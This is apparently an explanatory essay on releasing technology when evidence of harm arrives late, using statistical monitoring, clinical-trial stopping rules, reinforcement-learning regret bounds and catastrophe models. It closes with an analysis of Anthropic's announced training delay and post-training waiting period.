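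For rare incidents, this reasoning leads to a simple limit on growth. Suppose the developer has full results for N user-months, without a single incident. The true rate could still be as high as about 3/N incidents per user-month, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, another U user-months with unknown results would contain 3U/N incidents on average. If use grows at rate g and results take D months, U/N equals $e^{gD}-1$. A developer whose budget covers k incidents should therefore keep growth below the level at which

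$$3\,(e^{gD}-1)=k .$$

Use can double once per lag if the budget covers three incidents, but only once every 2.4 lags if it covers one, which is every 29 months when the lag is twelve months. A developer whose use doubles every three months with a twelve-month lag would need a budget of 45 incidents. The budget limits the expected number of incidents at a pessimistic rate, so the actual number could exceed it by chance.

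Harms that build slowly can also push a release over its budget. If a companion app does more damage the longer someone uses it, its effect on the same group of users looks worse at every stage. This resembles the case in which the algorithm of Li and colleagues exceeded its budget. Counting unknown results against the budget will not prevent this unless the forecast allows for the damage to keep growing.

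### A speed limit set by a regulator

A regulator may expect a developer that sets its own budget to choose one that is too large. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, studies how a regulator should slow down a firm that is too eager to expand and may know more than the regulator does.

In one model, a firm decides in each period how widely to deploy a technology. It can raise the level or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Wider deployment increases society's gain if the technology is beneficial and its loss if the technology is harmful. The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or receives more of the gain. People learn about the technology both by deploying it and by waiting, and some side effects become visible only after enough of both. The firm knows everything the regulator knows, and the regulator can't tell how much more the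 firm knows.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a ceiling on the level of the technology in each period. The regulator sets it at the path it would choose, using only its own information, if it ran the technology itself. The firm can go up to the ceiling without paying anything, but not beyond it. As the regulator learns more, it adjusts how far the ceiling rises. Gans's example of permanent adoption suggests how this might work. The ceiling would be 59% of users in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 59% otherwise.

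The paper proves that no policy the regulator could adopt has a better worst case for society than the speed limit, including taxes and subsidies that depend on the firm's whole history. A policy's worst case is how society fares under the most harmful combination of private knowledge and preferences that the model allows the firm. The result doesn't show that the speed limit is best on average, and a regulator who knew more about the firm might do better with another policy.

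The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator's own best path provides, because no policy can do better than that path when the firm has no private information. It then shows that the speed limit always provides at least as much, which is harder. A firm that expands as fast as the limit allows produces the regulator's path. A firm that expands more slowly does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open until it learns more. Since the firm is more eager to expand than society is, society gains from this restraint too.

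For example, suppose expansion is worth 1 to society if the technology is beneficial and −2 if it is harmful, while the firm gets 1 or −0.5. If both consider only the current period, society wants to stop when the probability of harm is above one third, but the firm stops only when it is above two thirds. So whenever the firm stops, society also wants it to stop. The proof extends this comparison to many periods by working backwards from the last one, and it accounts for the value of waiting.

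The paper also shows that, with finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may expand or hold back to influence them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain why a tax can fail where a ceiling works. In this earlier model, the firm learns only by developing the technology. Under a tax proportional to development, each step without a disaster can make the firm just optimistic enough to take another, when a regulator with the same belief would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and show that the resulting losses can be unlimited. This danger arises naturally when harms come as rare, large disasters.

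In the later paper, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. They may be right, but weak optimism relies on the same kind of evidence.

The speed-limit model doesn't fully capture reporting lags. It assumes that what people know depends on the current level of use and the date, but not on how long use has been at that level. A firm that reached a million users yesterday therefore knows as much as one that reached a million a year ago. This is reasonable if a laboratory discovers the harm on a certain date, but not if the harm appears six months after each person's first use. Then fast expansion leaves the regulator with less evidence at every level, which probably strengthens the argument for a limit. The regulator could base the ceiling on the amount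 of use whose results are still unknown, as in the budget calculation.

Irreversibility is also too strong an assumption for a model that a developer runs on its own servers and can switch off, though it is more realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download. Slower expansion can also give people time to develop safeguards or pass laws that make a harmful technology safe. The paper includes this benefit in an extension, and the main results still hold. The paper leaves open who should set the limits and how they could enforce them.

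### Noticing a rise in incidents

A system that was safe enough at first may become more dangerous when the developer updates it or users find new uses for it. The developer then has to distinguish a real rise in incidents from a few unlucky months. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real rise. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a small shift that occurs after 500 observations. With one alarm threshold, a detection rule caught the shift 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have shortened the delay but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

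The best-known method is the *cumulative-sum rule*. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of x incidents in a month at the normal rate and $f_1(x)$ the probability at the raised rate. Each month, the developer updates a running score:

$$W_n=\max\left\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\}.$$

Each month, the score rises if the data fit the raised rate better than the normal rate, and falls if they fit it worse. The score can't fall below zero, so a long safe period doesn't offset later signs of a problem. The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

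Suppose a system normally causes one incident a month, and the developer wants to detect a rise to two. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a steady average rate, a month with x incidents changes the score by 0.69x − 1. A month without incidents lowers it by 1, and a month with three raises it by 1.08.

After the change, the score rises each month by an average amount I, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, which measures how much information a month provides. Here it is 2 log 2 − 1 ≈ 0.39. If the developer accepts one false alarm every γ months on average, a threshold of log γ is high enough, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out. The average time to detection is then roughly

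$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}.$$

For one false alarm in 120 months, the threshold is about 4.8, and detection takes 4.8/0.39, or about 12 months. Suppose the first six months after the change bring 2, 1, 3, 0, 4 and 2 incidents. These average two a month, but the score has reached only 2.3, less than half the threshold.

The 12-month figure is rough because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. It is probably too high, because a threshold of log γ usually produces fewer false alarms than the developer allows, and a lower threshold would trigger an alarm sooner. The bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), which doesn't depend on false alarms being rare, guarantees an average of at most about 19 months in this example.

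A simpler rule is to raise the alarm after any month with five or more incidents. This would cause one false alarm in 273 months and take 19 months on average to detect the change. By the formula, a cumulative sum with the same rate of false alarms would take about 14.5 months, because it also uses evidence from months with three or four incidents.

The reporting lag adds to this. The table assumes that reports take six months to arrive and that the developer allows one false alarm in 120 months.

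| Incidents a month, before and after | Information per month | Months to detect from reports | Months including the reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.11 | 44 | 50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.39 | 12.4 | 18.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.55 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 and 20 | 3.86 | 1.2 | 7.2 |

With ten times as many incidents, the time to detect a doubling falls from 12.4 months to 1.2, but the reporting lag is still six months. A small developer could therefore gain a great deal by pooling its incident reports with reports on similar systems. A large developer already has plenty of reports and would gain more from getting them sooner.

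The developer has to count incidents relative to use. If use doubles every three months, incidents will double too, even if the system is no more dangerous than before. The developer also has to decide in advance how large an increase to look for. A score designed to detect a doubling tends to fall unless the incident rate rises by more than 44%, so it would detect a 40% increase only by chance. If a release is dangerous from the start, its own record will show no change, so the developer has to take the normal rate from an earlier version or another system.

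False alarms are much easier to tolerate if the response to them is mild. Accepting one a year instead of one in ten years cuts the time to detection in the example from 12.4 months to 6.4. If use doubles every three months, the system would have four times as many users by the later date. A developer could therefore stop adding users when the score reaches 2.5, which corresponds to one false alarm a year, and withdraw the system at 4.8.

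### Stopping while results are outstanding

When the alarm sounds, the developer still lacks results for everyone who used the system during the last lag. Clinical trials face a similar situation. In a *group sequential trial*, researchers examine the results at several planned dates and can stop early if the treatment clearly works or clearly doesn't. If results take months to arrive, there are patients at each date who have been treated but whose outcomes are not yet known. When the monitoring board of ASCLEPIOS, a stroke trial, recommended closing recruitment after 140 results, another 89 patients had incomplete records. The researchers continued to treat and follow them.

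After a trial stops, results from "pipeline" patients, who have been treated but not yet assessed, can make its outcome unclear. Hampson and Jennison's *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* describes a case where a trial stops because its test statistic is 2.4, just above the limit of 2.3. The pipeline results then lower the statistic to 2.1, and nobody knows whether the trial has succeeded.

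Their solution separates the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment. If the early results cross a boundary, the researchers stop adding patients, wait for the remaining results, and then apply a second threshold to all the data. They set both thresholds before the trial starts, allowing for how many results will be outstanding. In their designs, the second threshold for success is somewhat lower than the first, so a small drop in the statistic doesn't overturn the result.

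Delayed results make early stopping much less useful. When results are immediate, a trial with three analyses needs 29.6% fewer patients on average than a trial of fixed size. If the delay is a tenth of the time needed to recruit the maximum number of patients, the reduction is about 22%. If the delay is a quarter of that time, the reduction is only about half of what it is with no delay. In one of Hampson and Jennison's examples, a trial recruits one patient a day, and results take 90 days plus 30 days of data cleaning. By the first analysis, the trial has recruited 176 patients but can use the results of only 56.

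Results still outstanding when a trial stops rarely change the verdict, but they are valuable in close cases. Hampson and Jennison calculated their effect in a two-stage trial whose delay is 30% of the recruitment period. When a treatment has just reached the boundary for success, the remaining results overturn the verdict 54% of the time if the treatment doesn't work and only 4% of the time if it does. By analogy, a developer who suspends a system after a borderline alarm should expect the outstanding reports to justify reversing the suspension fairly often if the system is harmless, but only rarely if it is harmful.

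It is sometimes better to decide at once than to wait for outstanding results. When Hampson and Jennison valued a quick decision as well as a small number of patients, the best rule could have three responses. The trial ends with an immediate verdict if the results so far are extreme, stops recruiting and waits for the outstanding results if they are fairly clear, and continues recruiting if they are unclear. The range of results for which waiting is best widens as more results are outstanding. For AI, this suggests that if the evidence of harm is overwhelming, the system should be withdrawn at once, and if it is only strong, the system should be suspended until the remaining reports arrive.

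Methods of this kind are still unusual even in medicine. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (2023) notes that researchers don't typically use Hampson and Jennison's solution. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements*, a later tutorial by Baayen, Blanche and colleagues, describes the statistical methods as less well established for delayed results than for immediate ones.

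Stopping recruitment to a trial prevents new people from receiving the treatment, but when an AI developer stops accepting new customers, the existing ones keep using the system and may suffer new harm every day. To get the same protection, the developer has to suspend the system for everyone. It should also follow up with past users, as the stroke trial did with its 89 patients. If a medical chatbot has given wrong doses, contacting the people who asked about doses could reveal the extent of the harm months before hospitals report it, and some of those people may still be able to correct the dose.

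Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, weigh the cost of a trial against the value of choosing the better treatment for future patients. They divide a trial into three stages. In the first, researchers recruit patients but have no results yet. In the second, results arrive while recruitment continues, and the researchers can stop recruiting at any point. In the third, recruitment is over, and they choose a treatment once the remaining results arrive.

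If researchers start out confident that one treatment is better, they should run no trial. If they are quite unsure, they should begin recruiting and let the results determine when to stop. In between, they may do best to recruit a fixed number of patients and stop before the first result arrives. In one example, this middle range existed when the trial recruited another 1,000 pairs of patients before results arrived, but not when it recruited another 500.

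Chick and colleagues applied the model to a 1,058-patient trial of heart stents. Recruitment took about seven months and results took a year, so the researchers had treated every patient before the first result arrived. In the model, with a neutral initial belief and two million future patients, the best sequential plan is worth about $10 million more than the best plan of fixed size, and about $20 million more than a trial of the actual size. The remaining results would reverse the choice of treatment in at most 3% of cases.

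A developer that reaches all its users within seven months, when harms take a year to surface, is in the same position as the stent researchers. Its monitoring can't influence the expansion, so it has to choose the final number of users based on its initial beliefs.

In the stent example, slower recruitment made a sequential plan more attractive relative to a fixed one, but it lowered the total value of the trial because future patients waited longer for the better treatment. This result doesn't carry over directly to AI because the calculation leaves out the health of the patients in the trial, who are few compared with the two million who come later. In a rapid AI release, most of the people the system will ever affect may still have results outstanding.

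## Harms that build up or cannot be undone

Withdrawing a system limits the damage only if conditions then return to what they were before deployment. The bandit theorems assume that they do. A developer that tries a bad option for D rounds loses at most D, then switches to a better one and faces the same choices with the same payoffs as before. But withdrawing the coding assistant would not bring back the people who could review its code, and their absence would reduce the payoff in every later round.

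### When today's choice changes tomorrow's payoffs

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) represents lasting effects through a *state*, a summary of everything in the past that matters for the future. In each round the decision-maker sees the state $s$ and picks an option $a$. This yields a payoff $r(s,a)$ and leads to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. If a payoff one round later counts $\delta$ times as much, the best achievable total from state $s$ is

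$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\delta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Reinforcement learning studies how to choose well in an MDP without knowing the payoffs and probabilities in advance.

The following invented numbers describe a firm's monthly payoff with and without a coding assistant.

| State | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough reviewers | 3, with a 5% chance of losing them | 2 |
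| Too few reviewers | 1 | −1, with a 2% chance of recovering |

With or without reviewers, a firm does better in the current month if it uses the assistant. But a firm that always uses it loses its reviewers after 20 months on average and gets 1 a month from then on, while a firm that never uses it gets 2 a month. Starting to use it makes sense only for a firm that discounts the future by more than about 5% a month. A firm that has lost its reviewers and stops using the assistant to get them back would give up 2 a month for 50 months on average, and would then need another 100 months to make up the loss.

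A bandit algorithm would settle on the assistant, because it compares payoffs only in the states the firm actually reaches. The regret formula for bandits would give this firm zero regret, since the assistant beat the alternative each month in the state the firm was in. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to this measure because it counts an agent as successful if it does as well as possible after ruining its prospects. A better benchmark compares the firm with the best policy started from the same initial state, which may lead to different states.

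### Late feedback when every episode starts afresh

Most theorems on delayed feedback in reinforcement learning assume that time is divided into episodes. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies a learner that goes through N episodes of H decisions each. Payoffs and transition probabilities stay fixed, and feedback on an episode arrives D episodes later on average.

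The queues that work for bandits don't carry over, because the learner would have to know which states each episode passed through, and this information is late too. One of the methods that Howson and colleagues propose keeps the same policy until the number of reports on some combination of state, option and step has doubled. With S states and K options, the learner changes its policy about HSK times, apart from a logarithmic factor. At each change, about D episodes are still unreported, and each can lose at most H. Multiplying these numbers gives the delay term in

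$$R_N\;\lesssim\;2\,R_N^{\text{no delay}}+\frac{H^2SK\,D}{\log 2}.$$

As with stochastic bandits, delay adds a term to the regret bound that does not grow with the number of episodes but can be large. The term is about 830 for the coding example's two states and two options, with twelve monthly decisions per episode and a lag of one episode. An episode can lose at most 12, so this equals the maximum loss over about 69 years. In the researchers' simulations, regret rose in proportion to the average lag. A second method, which updates the policy whenever a report arrives, had the lowest regret even though its proven bound is usually worse.

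If an adversary sets the costs, delay multiplies regret, as it does with bandits. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves a regret bound of order √((D + 1)N), ignoring other factors, for a learner that eventually finds out what every choice would have cost. For a learner that sees only the costs of its own choices, the paper guarantees only ((D + 1)N)^(2/3). With N = 10,000 episodes and a lag of D = 100, the two expressions come to about 1,000 and 10,000. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) improves the second guarantee to a square root as well.

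*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) then matched the lower bound in its dependence on states, options, episodes and total delay, but not on episode length H, where its delay term grows like H³ and the lower bound like H. Its method creates delay on purpose by having the learner judge each policy using the episodes that come after it. In the meantime, the learner keeps changing its policy as if the reports were late.

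In all these results, whoever carries out the policy knows the current state, and only the learner's information arrives late. Lancewicki and colleagues note that when the state is observed late, even planning takes computing time that grows exponentially with the delay. AI deployment may well pose this harder problem, because a firm may not learn how few competent reviewers it has until something goes wrong.

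Resetting the model's state at the start of each episode suits a hospital that treats one patient after another, because a mistake with one patient does not change the condition of the next. In the coding case, the state should carry over, because the firm starts each year with the reviewers who remained at the end of the previous year.

### If the learner can always get back

Without fresh starts, the usual assumption is that the learner can get from any state to any other, which makes the MDP *communicating*. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this is equivalent to having a finite *diameter*. The diameter M is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. In the coding example it is 50 months, the time needed to get the reviewers back.

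UCRL2, a well-known algorithm from 2010, has a regret bound of order MS√(KT) in a communicating MDP. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers this to √(MGSKT) for a refined version, where G is the largest number of states that can follow any one choice. Without constants and logarithms, the newer bound falls below the maximum possible regret in the coding example after 400 months, or 33 years, and the older bound does so after 20,000 months. Both bounds assume immediate feedback.

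As the chance of recovery shrinks towards zero, the diameter grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. An infinite diameter is far worse when the learner can enter a state but never leave it than when the only obstacle is a state that nobody can reach. In the second case, regret can still be limited to growth of order √T, although *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that an efficient learner without prior knowledge cannot reduce it to logarithmic growth in T.

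### One state with no way out

Suppose limited release is worth 1 per round, and full release is worth 2 per round if it is harmless. If full release is harmful, it immediately moves the developer into a second state where every option is worth 0 forever. Feedback is immediate and perfectly accurate.

A developer that first tries full release in round t has a regret of T − t + 1 if the release is harmful and t − 1 if it is harmless. A developer that never tries it has a regret of 0 if it is harmful and T if it is harmless. The two regrets always add up to T, so no rule, even a random one, can keep both below T/2. If the developer could undo the damage, a single trial would show whether full release is harmful, and regret would never exceed 1.

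Plaut and colleagues describe a starker version, "Heaven or Hell", in which the first action leads to high or low rewards forever and a wrong choice has a regret of T − 1. A decision-maker can still choose using prior beliefs, which in the release example favour full release if the probability of harm is below one half. Trial and error cannot improve on that choice, because a wrong first action cannot be undone.

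The reporting lag does not matter here because the damage is immediate. It can decide the outcome when damage becomes permanent gradually. Suppose full release drives away 5% of the remaining reviewers each month, and firms cannot rebuild the profession once half of them have gone, which takes about 14 months. A developer that gets its evidence after six months can still reverse course because 74% of the reviewers remain, but by 18 months only 40% remain and it is too late. Cutting the lag from 18 months to 15 would not save the profession, but cutting it to 12 would. The bandit theorems do not capture this threshold, because in them each extra month of lag does roughly the same damage.

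### Asking someone who already knows

A learner facing unrecoverable states needs information that doesn't come from its own trials. It may be given a safe policy in advance, or be able to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor, as a medical AI might consult a supervising doctor. Each round's payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs instead of their sum.

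The researchers proved that asking for help is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that consults the mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is nearly certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, situations lie along a line divided into many sections, and the safe action varies unpredictably from one section to the next. Each mistake carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes very many mistakes.

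With 10,000 rounds, 1,000 sections and an average risk of 0.025% per mistake, an agent that hardly ever asks is wrong about half the time and has only a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a million rounds and about 31,600 sections, the average mistake is about 30 times less risky, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to 2%.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if catastrophes were impossible. The agent runs such an algorithm and, when the algorithm proposes an action, finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The algorithm makes mistakes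 rare, and the similarity check limits the harm they do. As the horizon grows, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to MDPs with unrecoverable states, where the agent also has to earn a high reward. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states. If n features describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that rate, over a million rounds, the agent would ask in about 3% of them with one feature and 53% with ten. The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity.

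Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so late reports of harm would not slow it down. But the mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and the agent is only as safe as the mentor. A pharmacist could be the mentor for a chatbot that recommends doses, but nobody can be the mentor for a release that may change how a whole profession trains its members, because nobody has seen the results of such a change.

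### Catastrophes that may already be under way

The agents described so far know when they have entered a bad state, but a developer may have passed a point of no return months ago without any sign of it. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, Review of Economic Studies, 2026) models this situation, with pandemics and climate change as examples.

In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner raises or lowers a level Q, such as the number of people infected or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. For AI, Q could be the share of hospitals that let a system prescribe drugs unsupervised. If Q passes a threshold whose position the planner doesn't know, it triggers a catastrophe, which happens after a random, exponentially distributed lag with mean ℓ. The planner sees the catastrophe when it happens but not the moment that triggered it. They compare this to skating on thin ice,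 where the skater can still turn back between the first crack and the break. Turning back doesn't prevent the break, but the skater is closer to shore when it happens.

They define the *legacy* of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Let $\bar Q_t$ be the highest level reached by time t, $F$ the planner's prior distribution for the threshold, and $\tau(x)$ the time when the level first passed $x$. The chance that a catastrophe is pending is

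$$B_t=\int_{x<\bar Q_t}e^{-(t-\tau(x))/\ell}\,dF(x),\qquad\text{and the legacy is}\qquad \pi_t=\frac{B_t}{1-F(\bar Q_t)+B_t}.$$

With only one step, this is the same calculation as for a single release with no reports of harm. With many steps, the legacy depends on their timing as well as the level reached. Suppose ten steps each had a 1% prior chance of containing the threshold, and the mean lag is twelve months. If the planner took all ten today, the legacy is 10%. If it took one every six months and the last one today, the legacy is 2.7%, because most of the catastrophes that the early steps could have triggered would have happened by now.

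The best policy depends on two target levels. The planner would stop raising the level at $Q_E$ if it knew that it had triggered nothing so far. It would aim for $Q_D$ if it knew that a catastrophe was coming. Let $g(Q)$ be the gain from a slightly higher level, $L(Q)$ the loss if the catastrophe happens at level Q, $L'(Q)$ the rate at which this loss rises with the level, and $h(Q)$ the chance of passing the threshold with the next small step. With a discount rate r, a planner that stops raising the level for good does so where

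$$g(Q)=\frac{1}{1+r\ell}\Big[(1-\pi)\,h(Q)\,L(Q)+\pi\,L'(Q)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of triggering a catastrophe, and the second is the extra damage if one is already on its way. Setting the legacy π to 0 gives $Q_E$, and setting it to 1 gives $Q_D$.

This condition applies when $Q_E$ is below $Q_D$, which happens if cutting back would do little to reduce the damage. For example, if thieves may have copied a model's weights, its developer gains little protection by using the model less. Starting from a low level, the planner raises the level and eventually stops raising it for good. The higher the legacy at that point, the higher the final level. In a simulated pandemic, the planner stops at 50 infections if the legacy is zero and closer to 110 if the legacy is high. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway, the planner might as well enjoy the benefits until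 it does, an attitude Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

If cutting back would greatly reduce the damage, $Q_D$ is below $Q_E$. For example, a hidden fault may one day disable a prescribing system in every hospital at once, and it would do less harm if fewer hospitals depended on the system that day. A planner with a high legacy should then lower the level and wait. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy falls, and the planner raises the level again. The planner eventually goes beyond the earlier peak and resumes experimenting if that peak was below $Q_E$, but stops at the peak if it was above $Q_E$. In another pandemic simulation, which starts with 230 infections, the planner imposes a longer lockdown when the initial legacy is higher, but infections always return to 230.

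Two planners with the same preferences and the same current level may be right to do opposite things because one reached that level faster. Models without a delay cannot produce this result. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, in which the decision-maker learns only when a resource reaches a new low, and any level already reached without a collapse is safe. With a delay, the decision-maker cannot be certain that a level is safe until long after reaching it.

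In one of Liski and Salanié's climate examples, the best plan above a critical legacy is the fatalistic one of continuing at full speed until the catastrophe comes. Applied to AI, this would give a developer that expands recklessly a reason to expand further, because expansion raises its legacy. The logic is sound if the legacy is high and cutting back is useless, but an AI developer would be estimating both with very little data and an interest in the answer. The planner in the model also knows the average lag and has a definite prior for the threshold, while no AI developer has comparable knowledge of catastrophes that have never happened.

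### Why a longer lag can favour experiments

The factor 1/(1 + rℓ) in the stopping condition is the average present value, when the planner triggers the catastrophe, of a loss of 1 at the time the catastrophe occurs. The table shows how this factor depends on the discount rate.

| Mean lag | 1% a year | 4% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 5 years | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
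| 20 years | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 50 years | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Discounting makes a slower catastrophe look milder today, even if it does just as much damage when it comes, so the planner is more willing to experiment. Suppose the next step would bring a gain of 1 and has a 1% chance of triggering a loss of 200 after an average of 20 years. Without discounting, the expected loss is 2, whatever the delay. A regulator that discounts at 1% a year puts it at 1.67 and refuses to take the step, while a company that discounts at 10% puts it at 0.67 and goes ahead.

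In the earlier analysis of reversible releases, a longer lag made release less attractive because the system kept doing harm until the evidence arrived. Here the loss comes at the end of the lag, so a longer lag postpones it. Which effect is stronger depends on when the harm occurs. Wrong doses, for example, do harm throughout the lag, while a hidden fault that brings down many systems at once does its harm at the end.

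The effect of discounting also reverses if the damage grows faster than the discount rate. If growing dependence on a system raises the eventual damage at rate v, the discount factor becomes 1/(1 + (r − v)ℓ), provided the denominator is positive. With a discount rate r of 4%, growth v of 10% a year and a mean lag ℓ of five years, the factor is 1.43, so delay makes the catastrophe count for more. The result that a longer lag favours experiments is therefore most reliable for a product whose use has levelled off.

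### A release every two months

The idea of a legacy also applies to a developer that keeps releasing new models. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of triggering a catastrophe if none is already under way, and the developer releases a model every C months. Each release adds to the legacy, and each month without a catastrophe reduces it. Just after a release, the legacy settles at

$$\pi=\frac{0.01}{1-e^{-C/\ell}}.$$

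For releases every two months, this gives the following values.

| Mean lag | Chance that an unseen catastrophe is under way |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 6.5% |
| 24 months | 12.5% |
| 60 months | 31% |

When the lag is much longer than the cycle, the legacy is close to 1% times the sum of the lag ratio and one half. For a twelve-month lag, the ratio is 6, so the legacy is about 6.5%.

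In the long run, the probability of a catastrophe in each two-month period is 1%, whatever the lag between a release and the catastrophe it causes. A ceiling on the risk that each release adds would therefore apply equally to a developer with a two-month lag and one with a twelve-month lag. But if both stop right after a release, the first still faces a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from its past releases, and the second a 6.5% chance. Waiting reduces this remaining risk only if no catastrophe happens. After a year without one, the risk is below 0.01% for the first developer and 2.5% for the second.

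Suppose that moving another thousand hospitals onto a system brings a one-off gain of 1, but adds a loss of 20 if a catastrophe happens while they are on it. One of Liski and Salanié's climate examples has this linear form. In that example, a planner already above $Q_E$ should cut back if the legacy times the discounted loss exceeds the gain. With a discount rate of 4% a year and a twelve-month lag, the cut-off is a legacy of 5.2%. A developer with that lag and a legacy of 6.5% should therefore move some hospitals off the system for a while, but one with a two-month lag and a legacy of 1.6% should keep them on it.

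The percentages assume a constant 1% risk, exponential lags with a known mean, and a developer that has been releasing long enough for the legacy to approach its final value. With a twelve-month lag, the legacy takes about three years to get within a twentieth of that value. The percentages are for the moment just after a release. Just before the next one, the legacy is 5.6% instead of 6.5% for a twelve-month lag, and 0.6% instead of 1.6% for a two-month lag. If each release could trigger a separate catastrophe, the 6.5% would fall to 6.4%.

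The assumption that each release adds a new risk matters much more. If successive models differ little, there may instead be a single 1% chance that they all share the same fatal flaw. The first release would then trigger the flaw if it exists, later releases would add no risk, and the legacy would never rise above 1%. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk per release may grow, and the legacy will keep rising instead of levelling off.

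## Waiting periods and risk ceilings proposed for AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced two delays in November 2026. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.) It also began a trial waiting period of 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented both delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with principles he wants in legislation.

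The training delay may reduce the harm a model can do, while the 14-day wait, which applies to a model that already exists, may reveal harm. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the training delay gives Anthropic time to protect the next model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's two reasons for the 14-day wait: it stops a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor, and it gives researchers more time to study the model first.

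### How much the delays slow down AI

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates from its own modelling that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its research and development while the pretraining run waits. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. A plausible reason for the small effect is that researchers can improve their methods during the delay, so the run starts later but from a better position.

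A 14-day wait has a larger effect if it applies to every new model throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The table also shows the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, and the cap that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes on the computing power companies may use for capabilities research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
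|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

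Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The medians come from wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude are to come, so even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits would add up to 84 days.

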